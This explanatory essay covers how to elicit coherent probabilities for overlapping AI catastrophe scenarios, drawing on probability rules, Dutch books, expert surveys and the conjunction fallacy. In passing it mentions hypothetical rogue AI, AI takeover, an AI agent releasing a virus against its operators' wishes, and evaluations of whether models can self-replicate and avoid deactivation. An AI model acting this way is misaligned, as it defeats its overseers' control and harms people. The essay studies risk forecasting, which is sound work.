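# Eliciting Coherent Probabilities over Overlapping AI Catastrophe Scenarios

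## What makes a set of catastrophe probabilities coherent

Forecasts of AI catastrophe are probabilities people give to outcomes such as human extinction through AI, or the death of a large share of the world's population. Researchers collect them mainly through surveys, since there are no past cases to count. One of the largest is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts runs among authors at leading AI venues. In its 2023 round, 1,321 researchers gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" through AI. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers running from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*).

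Those answers come from different people, who may simply disagree, but one person's answers to linked questions can contradict each other. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone by 2100 at 5%, and the chance that AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 at 3%. Each figure looks reasonable alone, but killing everyone is one way of killing over 10%, so the second figure should be at least as large as the first. Together, the two figures imply that the chance of a catastrophe that kills over 10% of people but leaves survivors is 3% − 5% = −2%.

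In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) illustrate the same error with an election forecast that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote but a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. They regard such contradictions as normal in forecasts by language models, which typically receive each question separately. The link between two questions is easy to see when they concern vote margins, but often harder to see when they concern AI catastrophes.

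A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the axioms of probability, so that the probabilities could all come from one distribution. Under these axioms, every probability is between 0% and 100%, an outcome that is certain has probability 100%, and if two outcomes cannot both happen, the probability of one or the other is the sum of their probabilities.

### Outcomes and the table behind them

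An outcome here is anything that either happens or doesn't by a stated date. Two outcomes are nested if one contains the other, as "AI kills over 10% of people" contains "AI kills everyone". They overlap if they can happen together but neither contains the other. The union of several outcomes is the outcome that at least one of them happens.

Take three outcomes, all by 2100:

- M: AI misuse kills over 10% of people.
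- L: loss of control over AI kills over 10% of people.
- X: humanity goes extinct through AI.

M and L overlap. Kauk asked 241 language models for the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, using definitions of malicious use and rogue AI from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. Malicious use means that people deliberately use powerful AI to cause widespread harm, for example by spreading uncontrolled AI agents. Rogue AI refers to the difficulty of controlling agents far more intelligent than humans. If a terrorist group releases such an agent and it kills a billion people, both M and L have happened. Kauk avoided this overlap by requiring each model to choose exactly one primary cause.

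Kauk also lists competitive races and organizational failures as causes. To keep the example small, suppose every AI catastrophe on this scale counts as misuse, loss of control, or both. The union of M and L is then "AI kills over 10% of people". X lies inside that union but not inside either M or L alone, since extinction could come by either route.

A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. "Extinction through AI" and "no extinction through AI" form a partition, but M and L do not, because both or neither could happen. The finest partition the example needs lists every combination of M, L and X happening or not happening, and these combinations are the elementary outcomes. The figures here only illustrate the arithmetic and are not anyone's estimates.

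| What kills over 10% of people | No extinction through AI | Extinction through AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse only | 5% | 1% | 6% |
| Loss of control only | 5% | 3% | 8% |
| Both | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Neither | 84% | 0% | 84% |
| Total | 95% | 5% | 100% |

Every other outcome is a set of cells, and its probability is the sum of those cells. M covers the "misuse only" and "both" rows, so P(M), the probability of M, is 6% + 2% = 8%. Similarly, P(L) is 10%, P(X) is 5%, and the probability of the union of M and L is 16%. The cell for extinction through AI with neither cause is zero by definition, which leaves seven cells. Those seven sum to 100%, so any six of them determine the whole table. A survey that collects only P(M), P(L) and P(X) therefore provides three of the six numbers needed.

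A conditional probability is the probability of one outcome assuming that another happens. The cells in which loss of control (L) happens total 10%, and the ones among them that end in extinction total 4%, so the probability of extinction given loss of control is 4% out of 10%, or 40%. The reverse, the probability of loss of control given extinction, is 4% out of 5%, or 80%. A question about the most likely cause of an extinction, like Kauk's, concerns the probability of a cause given extinction, so the answer is little help in estimating how deadly a loss of control would be.

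### The rules, checked against the table

An outcome cannot be more likely than a broader outcome that includes it. X, at 5%, satisfies this rule because it lies inside the union of M and L, at 16%. The person who gave 5% and 3% broke the rule by assigning the higher probability to the narrower outcome.

The probabilities in a partition must sum to 100%, as they do for the four rows (6% + 8% + 2% + 84%) and the two columns (95% + 5%). A related error, harder to spot by eye, is giving a combined range a probability that differs from the sum of its parts. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked language models how likely a stock's return was to land in various ranges. In one case the answers were 0.4000 for a fall of up to one standard deviation, 0.3833 for a rise of up to one, and 0.8167 for the two ranges together, although the parts add to 0.7833.

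By inclusion-exclusion, the probability of a union of overlapping outcomes is the sum of their separate probabilities minus what that sum double-counts. For M and L, this is 8% + 10% − 2% = 16%. With three outcomes, one adds the single probabilities, subtracts the overlap of each pair, and adds back the triple overlap, which gives 8% + 10% + 5% − 2% − 2% − 4% + 1% = 16%. Including extinction (X) leaves the total unchanged because X already lies inside the union. Simply adding the three risks would give 23%.

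The product rule says that the probability of two outcomes both happening is the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first. If loss of control has a probability of 10%, and extinction given loss of control has a probability of 40%, then the probability of both is 4%. Starting instead with extinction at 5%, and loss of control given extinction at 80%, also gives 4%. The two results must agree, which makes the rule a useful test of coherence. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, tried it on 133 people at an economics conference, nearly all of them economists. They told each person that, among men in their fifties without symptoms, 5% test positive on a blood test for prostate cancer and 2.5% have the cancer. They then asked for the probability of cancer given a positive test and the probability of a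 positive test given cancer. By the product rule, the first answer must be exactly half the second and so can't exceed 50%, but 36 people gave a higher figure.

The law of total probability calculates an outcome's probability by multiplying the probability of each cell in a partition by the outcome's probability given that cell, then adding the results. Summing over the rows gives extinction a probability of 6% × 1/6 + 8% × 3/8 + 2% × 1/2 + 84% × 0, which is 1% + 3% + 1% + 0% = 5%. M and L don't form a partition because they overlap. Extinction has a 25% chance given M and a 40% chance given L, so treating them as separate branches gives 8% × 25% + 10% × 40% = 6%. This is one percentage point too high because it counts twice the cases where misuse and loss of control both happen and humanity dies out.

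A forecaster's answers are coherent if one can fill in the table with non-negative numbers that reproduce every answer. Checking the answers in pairs can miss a conflict. Suppose a forecaster gives M 8%, L 10% and X 20%. No two of these figures conflict, but every extinction in the example is also a case of M or L, so X can't exceed 18% and no set of non-negative numbers in the table reproduces all three answers.

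### What separate probabilities tell us about a union

Survey respondents often rate risks one at a time without stating the overlaps, but their separate figures still limit the probability of the union. Given only 8% for M and 10% for L, the probability of the union is between 10% and 18%. It is 10% if misuse kills on that scale only when loss of control does too, and 18% if the two never happen together. In general, the probability of a union is at least that of its most likely member, and at most the sum of its members' probabilities or 100%, whichever is smaller.

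To get a single number, people often assume independence, meaning that the occurrence of one outcome leaves the probability of the other unchanged. The probability of both is then 8% × 10% = 0.8%, and the probability of at least one is 17.2%. This is close to the maximum of 18% because, when two outcomes are both improbable, assuming independence gives nearly the same result as assuming that they exclude each other.

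Independence is also a doubtful assumption for AI risks, because very capable systems would presumably make both misuse and loss of control more likely. The table reflects this, since loss of control has a probability of 25% given misuse (2% out of 8%) but only 10% overall. The probability that at least one risk occurs is much more uncertain for longer lists. If ten risks have a probability of 5% each, those answers alone imply only that it is between 5% and 50%. Assuming independence would put it at about 40%.

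### Why contradictions matter

The classic argument for coherence is that incoherent probabilities leave a person open to a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, the philosopher Frank Ramsey made this point in passing. Bruno de Finetti introduced the word "coherent" in 1937.

Suppose the person who gave 5% for AI killing everyone and 3% for AI killing over 10% of people can trade a ticket on each outcome that pays $100 if it happens. If the stated probabilities are this person's fair prices, they will buy or sell the extinction ticket for $5 and the other ticket for $3. A bookmaker sells them the extinction ticket and buys the other from them.

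| What happens | Extinction ticket, bought for $5 | "Over 10%" ticket, sold for $3 | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills 10% of people or fewer | −$5 | +$3 | −$2 |
| AI kills over 10%, some survive | −$5 | −$97 | −$102 |
| AI kills everyone | +$95 | −$97 | −$2 |

Any violation of the axioms allows a book of this kind. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example for a partition. If exactly one of two outcomes must happen and someone gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, that person pays 1.10 for tickets on both and gets back 1.00. Lehman and Kemeny each proved the converse in 1955, that if someone's probabilities are coherent, no finite set of such bets guarantees them a loss.

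Andrews and Sarkar use this argument to measure incoherence as the largest profit a bookmaker can guarantee per dollar of total stake. In the case above, that is $2 on $200 of tickets, or 1%. The measure also equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, where distance is the largest change to any one figure. Here, moving both numbers to 4% changes each by one percentage point. The measure depends on which questions are asked, and adding questions can raise it but never lower it. A person who answers a single question with a number from 0% to 100% is always coherent, so a survey with very few questions will reveal few contradictions.

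The argument has obvious gaps as advice about money, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them. An incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a clever bookmaker. The same bets in reverse would give that person a sure gain, which the philosopher Alan Hájek calls a "Czech Book". Hájek also proposes a repair, which starts from the point that people should accept better-than-fair bets as well as fair ones. A further problem with bets on human extinction is that nobody would be alive to collect the winnings.

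Incoherence is better understood as a kind of inconsistency, which is how Ramsey and de Finetti themselves preferred to see it. The person in the example puts a higher price on a ticket that pays in fewer cases. A government that accepted both figures would have grounds to spend more on preventing extinction than on preventing every AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, extinction included. Yuan and colleagues argue, without appealing to bets, that forecasts exist to inform decisions and that a decision maker can't do much with two conflicting numbers.

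### Coherent and wrong

A set of probabilities can be coherent and still be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar note that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. In the running example, multiplying the six catastrophe cells by five and cutting "neither" to 20% gives extinction a probability of 25%. Dividing the six cells by a hundred instead gives it a probability of 0.05%. Both tables keep the probability of extinction given loss of control at 40%, and because both obey every rule above, the axioms give no reason to prefer one to the other.

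The evidence is mixed on whether people who give coherent probabilities tend to be more accurate. Berg and colleagues surveyed economists, 24 of whom gave answers that fitted the product rule exactly. Those 24 were no better than the other respondents at estimating how many men get prostate cancer and die of it, and they included the two least accurate respondents in the sample. Andrews and Sarkar, however, found that the more coherent of 15 language models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Berg and colleagues measured consistency on one pair of numbers and accuracy on another, which makes a link harder to find. Andrews and Sarkar took both measures from the same forecasts, and a more capable model probably does better on both. Neither result transfers easily to AI catastrophe, because nobody can yet score the answers.

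Repairing a contradiction has the same limits. Yuan and colleagues move the election forecasts of 40% and 50% to the nearest coherent pair, 45% and 45%. If the true probabilities were 40% and 30%, the repair would make the first forecast wrong when it had been exactly right. The combined squared error would still fall, from 0.040 to 0.025, as a theorem guarantees for such corrections, but the repair doesn't show which forecast was wrong.

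The person who said 5% and 3% may not have made a mistake. If they took "AI kills over 10% of people" to mean a catastrophe with survivors, the two outcomes are mutually exclusive, so the figures are coherent and the chance of either is 8%.

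## How AI catastrophes are defined and where the definitions overlap

People can read a single outcome in two ways, as the person who said 5% and 3% may have done. A bigger problem is that published estimates often concern different outcomes. These estimates are usually called p(doom). According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), what people include in "doom" varies, but it is generally human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization.

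*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) repeats a list of p(doom) estimates, with the AI researchers Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton at 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%. The paper presents them as probabilities of extinction from losing control of superintelligent AI, but the Wikipedia article behind the list defines p(doom) more broadly, as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes". The paper also quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25%. His estimate was for something going badly wrong on the scale of civilization, including harm by people, organizations and countries as well as by the AI model itself.

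A question about AI catastrophe has to specify how bad the outcome must be, what AI has to do with it, by when it must happen, and what respondents should assume. Researchers have made these choices differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) used one threshold for extinction and a lower one for catastrophe. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a 2023 follow-up whose definition also covers collapse. Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, asked about the value of the future. The ESPAI wording is still in use. Kauk put it to language models, and Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, put it to the audience of a book talk at Harvard.

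| Outcome | Asked by | Role of AI | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Rosenberg and colleagues | Separate questions for misuse, deliberate action by AI, and accidents | 2100 |
| Fewer than 5,000 people alive | XPT | AI causes it | 2100 |
| Over 10% of people dead within five years | XPT | AI causes it | 2100 |
| Over 60% of people dead within five years | Rosenberg and colleagues | Would not have happened without AI developed after 2022 | 2100 |
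| Extinction or "unrecoverable collapse": yearly world GDP under $1 trillion (in 2022 dollars), or under 1 million people, for at least a million years | Rosenberg and colleagues | Would not have happened without AI developed after 2022 | Collapse begins before 2100 |
| "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | ESPAI, Kauk, Kestin and Soares | "Future AI advances" cause it | None |
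| The future turns out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been | Bensinger | Too little technical safety research, or AI systems that don't do what their deployers wanted | None |

### Which outcomes contain which

The simplest way to compare these definitions is to apply them to a few imagined futures. AI is assumed to be the cause in each, so only severity matters.

| What happens | Extinction | Under 5,000 alive | Over 10% dead in five years | Extinction or disempowerment | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | Drastic loss of value |
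|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| All but 3,000 people die within a year, and their descendants rebuild | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| A pandemic kills 20% of people in a year, and the rest recover | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Births fall until 500,000 people remain, for good | No | No | No | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems take power for good, kill nobody, and the economy grows | No | No | No | Yes | No | Arguable |
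| A human dictatorship uses AI to rule the world for good | No | No | No | Arguable | No | Yes |

Human extinction would also meet all the other definitions, with one exception. If AI sterilized humanity and the last generation died of old age, humanity would go extinct without AI ever killing 10% of people within five years. A participant in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues raised this possibility, wondering why an immortal AI would hurry when it could sterilize people slowly. Except in slow declines, any outcome that meets the "under 5,000 alive" definition also meets the "over 10% dead" definition.

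Most of the remaining pairs of definitions overlap only partly. A pandemic that kills 20% of people is a catastrophe by the XPT's standard but far from an existential one, while an AI takeover that kills no one is existential but doesn't meet the XPT's standard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore counts extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as existential catastrophes, and argues that a death toll can't measure how severe one is. Disempowerment in particular can begin without a disaster.

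Probability estimates vary greatly with the severity of the outcome, even when the forecasters and the deadline stay the same. In the XPT, the median AI expert gave AI a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of causing extinction. The median superforecaster (a generalist selected for accuracy on short-range questions) gave 2.13% and 0.38%. Quoting the catastrophe figure as "the risk from AI" gives a number four to six times as high as quoting the extinction figure.

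### Direct cause, tool or contributing condition

AI can be the direct cause of a catastrophe, a tool people use to cause it, or a condition without which it would not have happened. Bensinger's question about AI systems that don't do what their deployers wanted covers only the first role. It excludes a case where a terrorist group tells an AI model to help wipe out humanity and the model obeys. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) covers all three roles. Three of its scenarios involve AI systems with the wrong goals, one involves deliberate misuse, and one is a war between humans that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.

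Rosenberg and colleagues count a catastrophe as caused by AI if over 80% of a chosen panel of researchers believe that it would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. Since the panel probably couldn't meet after an extinction, the rule is mainly useful for specifying what forecasters should imagine.

An AI-assisted pandemic shows how much a forecast can depend on the rule. Suppose the pandemic kills everyone, so its severity is not in question, and a forecaster gives a 7% chance to such a pandemic with some AI involvement. The split of that 7% below is only illustrative.

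| Part that AI plays | Probability | Direct cause | Tool | Necessary condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent makes and releases the virus against its operators' wishes | 1% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Terrorists make the virus with an AI model and would have failed without it | 3% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Terrorists use an AI model but would have succeeded without it | 1% | No | Yes | No |
| Terrorists use no AI, but would never have organized without mass unemployment due to AI | 2% | No | No | Yes |
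| Total | 7% | 1% | 4% | 6% |

The same set of beliefs gives a total of 1%, 4% or 6%, depending on the rule. The outcomes covered by the last two rules overlap only partly, so converting one total into the other requires the probabilities in the individual rows. Lists of risks have a similar problem, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that some of its 24 risk areas overlap or interact.

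Forecasters don't always apply the rule as written. A skeptic in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, given the alias Blake, thought a lethal virus would probably count if bad actors had used AI to create it, as would a nuclear war if AI had shifted the balance of power. Blake added that by 2100 it would be hard to think of a disaster on this scale without a major AI component, other than an asteroid strike. But having an AI component is a weaker condition than being impossible without AI (see the third row of the table). A forecaster who uses the weaker condition instead ends up estimating the chance of disaster from almost any cause.

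### Deadlines and assumptions

A later deadline can't lower the probability of an event, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Clarke and colleagues asked about an existential catastrophe due to AI and got a median estimate of 5% for the next 50 years and 10% for any time at all. The ESPAI wording in the table has no deadline, so its results are best compared with the 10% median.

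Rosenberg and colleagues required only that a collapse begin before 2100. One skeptic started at 0.1%, then noticed that a disaster this century would count even if extinction followed in 2120 or 2220, and raised the forecast to 0.3% partly for that reason. The skeptic lowered it to 0.2% after looking more closely at the GDP threshold and working out that an economy that small would mean the death of at least about 85% of the population. The forecast changed partly because the skeptic was still working out what the question meant.

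Assumptions are the easiest of the four choices to miss. Kestin and Soares surveyed people attending a talk about AI killing everyone, and told them to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. The median among the ESPAI's researchers, who saw no such clause, was 5%. Kestin and Soares say the clause may have pushed estimates up, but it is impossible to tell by how much, because their respondents had also chosen to attend the talk and picked from ranges instead of typing a number.

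A clause like this can change the answer. Suppose someone gives unimpeded development a 60% chance, and gives catastrophe a 30% chance if development is unimpeded and a 5% chance otherwise. Their answer is 30% with the clause and 60% × 30% + 40% × 5% = 20% without it.

Questions that suppose advanced AI gets built can also raise forecasts of catastrophe, especially among respondents who think such AI is unlikely. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median concerned participant gave an 88% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. If only AI that capable could cause an existential catastrophe, supposing that it gets built would raise a 20% forecast to about 23% (20% / 0.88). For someone who gives such AI a 30% chance, it would raise a 6% forecast to 20%.

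Respondents may also add their own assumptions. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% to the question about AI systems that don't do what their deployers wanted, but noted that, read literally, the question might cover futures in which nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. On a narrower reading, this person would have answered about 15%.

### Two groups, several outcomes

Rosenberg and colleagues give the clearest evidence of how much disagreement about AI risk depends on which outcome is being forecast. In April and May 2023, they brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about the risk. The 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI extinction by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, and the team expected them to put the probability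 of existential catastrophe above 10%. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued on a forum and debated in pairs by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The skeptics and the concerned participants barely converged. The skeptics' median forecast for existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them cited the policy response to AI that spring rather than anything the skeptics had said. The participants also searched for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the groups closer together. One of the best they found was whether evaluators will find that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation. On average, learning the answer would close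 about 5% of the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant.

The gap looks very different for a wider set of bad outcomes. The researchers asked about extinction through AI, a fall in population to below half its 2023 level, and self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10 in the median country because of AI.

| Outcome | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
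| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |
| Over 60% of people dead within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 |
| Any of the wider set before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Any of the wider set within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |

In the table, the two groups come close in both ratio and percentage points only over the longer period. With the deadline fixed at 2100, the wider set shrinks the ratio but increases the gap from about 20 to about 27 percentage points.

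Skeptics and concerned participants give similar total probabilities to the same category of catastrophe, but the skeptics mostly have low well-being in mind, while the concerned participants mostly have deaths in mind. For the period before 2100, the median skeptic gave 4% to low well-being through misuse of AI, 2.5% to low well-being through AI's own failings, and at most 0.03% to any one route to extinction. The median concerned participant gave 12% to AI deliberately causing extinction.

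The totals are also approximate. Rosenberg and colleagues got 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics by subtracting from 100% each group's median probability that none of these things would happen. They also asked about three successive periods, and the skeptics' medians for those periods (7.6%, 12% and 20%) add up to 39.6%, about the same as the concerned group's total. The two methods can give different totals because a different person may give the median answer to each question.

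The team first wanted a broader definition of existential catastrophe, closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, that would have included an "unrecoverable dystopia" and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. After interviewing several experts, they still had no satisfactory criteria for deciding whether either had happened. Their concerned advisers thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough.

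One commenter on the study disagreed, and expected the definition to capture only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe that AI takeover might cause. In the takeovers this commenter considered typical, the economy grows enormously and the AI systems keep some humans around, so neither threshold is met. The commenter suggested asking whether the AI systems in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to. The researchers found this helpful, and the Forecasting Research Institute has acknowledged that its definition of "AI takeover" may not match people's intuitions about which futures are good or bad.

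### What safety researchers thought they were answering

Even people who work on AI risk, and know its vocabulary, can find a survey question ambiguous. In May 2021, Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 such people, and 44 replied. The median was 20% for a drastic loss of the future's value because of a lack of technical safety research, and 30% for such a loss because AI systems don't do what their deployers wanted. One respondent found the phrase "drastically less than it could have been" confusing, because it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been better still or the destruction of the world. The respondent tried to "split the difference".

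Clarke and colleagues sent a survey to 135 researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. They defined an existential catastrophe as one in which intelligent life from Earth dies out too early or loses most of its potential for good. They counted it as due to AI if humanity could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes misuse and war, and even a future in which humanity survives but makes too little use of AI. If lost potential and lost value mean the same thing, the same person should give this outcome at least as high a probability as Bensinger's second outcome. Yet the median was 10%, compared with Bensinger's 30%.

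The two surveys reached different people, which explains some of this. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who gave very high estimates, made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and 1 of 43 in the earlier one. But an organizer of the earlier survey suspected that some respondents had read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", because people often skip the clarifications. This could have happened even though the team tested the questions in about ten "walkthroughs" before the launch, according to *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk*.

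Nobody knows how many people misread "existential catastrophe" as extinction, but the effect could be sizable. If everyone in a group puts existential catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 8%, and 40% of them give their extinction figure when asked about existential catastrophe, the group's mean is 60% × 20% + 40% × 8% = 15.2% instead of 20%. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many AI researchers have had little exposure to core AI safety concepts, so misreading is presumably more likely in surveys of AI researchers in general.

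In a February 2026 survey, the organizers of an upcoming summit on existential security asked attendees, mostly leading figures in AI safety, for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave probabilities from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. These are not estimates of AI risk alone, because the question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking mainly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

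Respondents also disagreed about disempowerment. One would not count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. The 25% therefore can't be compared directly with the XPT experts' 3% for extinction, because the two groups answered different questions.

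### Broad and narrow definitions

Broad definitions are useful because they cover what people are worried about. If AI systems took permanent control of the world and left everyone alive, that would not count as a catastrophe on a question about deaths. Narrow questions can also hide a forecaster's concern. One of the concerned participants in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans don't immediately die out, and tentatively put the probability of such a takeover at 10%. On a question about extinction or disempowerment, most of that 10% would presumably have stayed in the total.

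The case for narrow definitions is that respondents know what they are being asked and someone can eventually check their answers. Tim van Erven, a researcher who took part in the ESPAI, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey's extinction questions named no mechanism, AI capability or date. Broad terms also carry value judgments. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, and the median answers were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Some participants said they wouldn't necessarily consider this displacement bad.

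Exact wording doesn't always make an outcome checkable, though. "Over 10% of people dead within five years" is both exact and checkable, since survivors could count the dead. A GDP below $1 trillion for a million years is just as exact, but no one alive today will live long enough to find out whether it happened. Defining one term exactly can also require defining another. To define extinction, Rosenberg and colleagues had to define a human. They used three alternative tests (descent from the humans of 2022, the ability to have children with them, or the verdict of biology professors) and added an exception in case everyone chooses to become digital.

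The best compromise is probably to ask for the probability of each narrow outcome separately and let readers add them up. Someone who gives 5% to extinction and 6% to permanent disempowerment without extinction has also given 11% to the union, so readers don't have to guess which of the three numbers was meant. Rosenberg and colleagues did something like this for the period before 2100, using 11 outcomes worded to be mutually exclusive. This approach takes more work from everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues also had to discard one skeptic's answers to four of the questions because of their own wording mistake, and several people left "Other" blank.

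## How listing and grouping outcomes changes the answers

Asking about each narrow outcome separately clarifies what people are forecasting, but it can also change their forecasts. People tend to assign a higher probability to an outcome when the question describes how it might happen, or when a list splits it into several parts. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on other subjects, such as politics, illness and cars that won't start, so applying it to AI catastrophes is an inference. However, one of these effects also appears in ESPAI, where the group asked about extinction or disempowerment through loss of control gave a higher median than the group asked the broader question about AI.

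### Detailed scenarios that seem likelier than the bare event

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, which breaks the rule for nested outcomes. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether more than 3,000 people followed this rule. The sample included 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts.

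One group of these forecasters estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The geometric mean, an average that reduces the effect of a few large answers, was 0.14% for the first group and 0.47% for the second. Adding the invasion can't raise the probability, but the second group's average was more than three times the first's. Similarly, students in Canada gave 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowns over 1,000 people, and 3.1% to a California earthquake that causes such a flood.

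Each person saw only one version of these questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. In a better-known problem, Tversky and Kahneman showed both outcomes to the same people. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a former philosophy student deeply concerned with discrimination and social justice. Of 142 undergraduates, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

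The usual explanation is that people judge how well a description fits, and feminism fits Linda. When the question called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone followed the rule. The invasion of Poland works differently because it gives the diplomatic break a cause. People find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are, and the higher conditional figure probably raises their answers. Similarly, someone asked whether terrorists will use AI to make a virus that kills over 10% of people might think mostly about how deadly the virus would be and too little about whether anyone would make it.

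Misreading the question doesn't fully explain the students' error. Some may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", but 57% of another 75 students still made the error when the wording was "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Many of 260 students made a similar error when they bet on rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. They chose the sequence GRGRRR over RGRRR, although the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does. Some psychologists argue that "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary speech, but that can't explain these bets.

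### What makes the error rarer

Real money made little difference to the bets on the die. Of the students who could win $25, 65% chose the longer sequence, as did 62% of those who only imagined the bet. Expertise didn't help either. Tversky and Kahneman asked 103 hospital doctors to rank lists of symptoms by probability. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the list included partial paralysis, which is rare in such patients, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a common symptom. Across five such problems, doctors ranked the pair of symptoms above the rare one alone 91% of the time. Nearly all of them said afterwards that they had assumed a patient with a listed symptom could have others too.

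Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was easy to see. When the two statements about Linda were hidden in a list of eight, 85% of 32 doctoral students in decision science made the error. When 64 graduate students who had taken statistics courses rated the statements in a more transparent format, 36% made it.

Changing the question helped more. Tversky and Kahneman described a health survey of adult men to people with no statistical training, then asked them how many of the men had had a heart attack, and how many were over 55 and had had one.

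| Form of the question | People | Gave the narrower group the higher figure |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage of men | 147 | 65% |
| Percentage of men, after estimating the share over 55 | 159 | 31% |
| Number out of 100 men | 117 | 25% |
| Number out of 100 men, after estimating the number over 55 | 360 | 11% |

Counting cases is hard to apply to AI catastrophe because there is only one future, so respondents have no sample of 100 worlds to picture. Asking about each part of a scenario first is easier to adapt. A survey could ask for the probability that terrorists release an AI-designed virus, and for the probability that any AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people, before asking for the probability that terrorists release an AI-designed virus that kills over 10% of people.

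These error rates don't measure how common the fallacy is in general, because Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to provoke it. They regard it as a symptom of a broader tendency to overestimate outcomes that fit a story or come easily to mind. A forecaster who obeys the conjunction rule can still overestimate such outcomes.

### Support theory and the unpacking effect

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler turned these observations into a general model in *Support Theory* (1994). In this model, people attach probabilities to descriptions of outcomes, so two descriptions of the same outcome can get different probabilities. Each description has a level of support, written s, which stands for the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. If exactly one of A and B must happen, the judged probability of A is

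P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose a forecaster's support is 1 for "AI catastrophe" and 9 for "no AI catastrophe." The forecaster then gives catastrophe a probability of 1/10, or 10%, and no catastrophe 90%. Checking that the two answers add up to 100% therefore reveals nothing wrong.

We can now split the catastrophe into three parts that can't happen together: misuse alone, loss of control alone, and any other AI catastrophe. Each part brings its own evidence to mind, and their levels of support might be 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The total is 1.8, so the probability of a catastrophe rises to 1.8/10.8, or 16.7%. This increase, called the unpacking effect, follows from the assumption that a broad description has less support than its parts do in total, because people don't think of all the parts unprompted.

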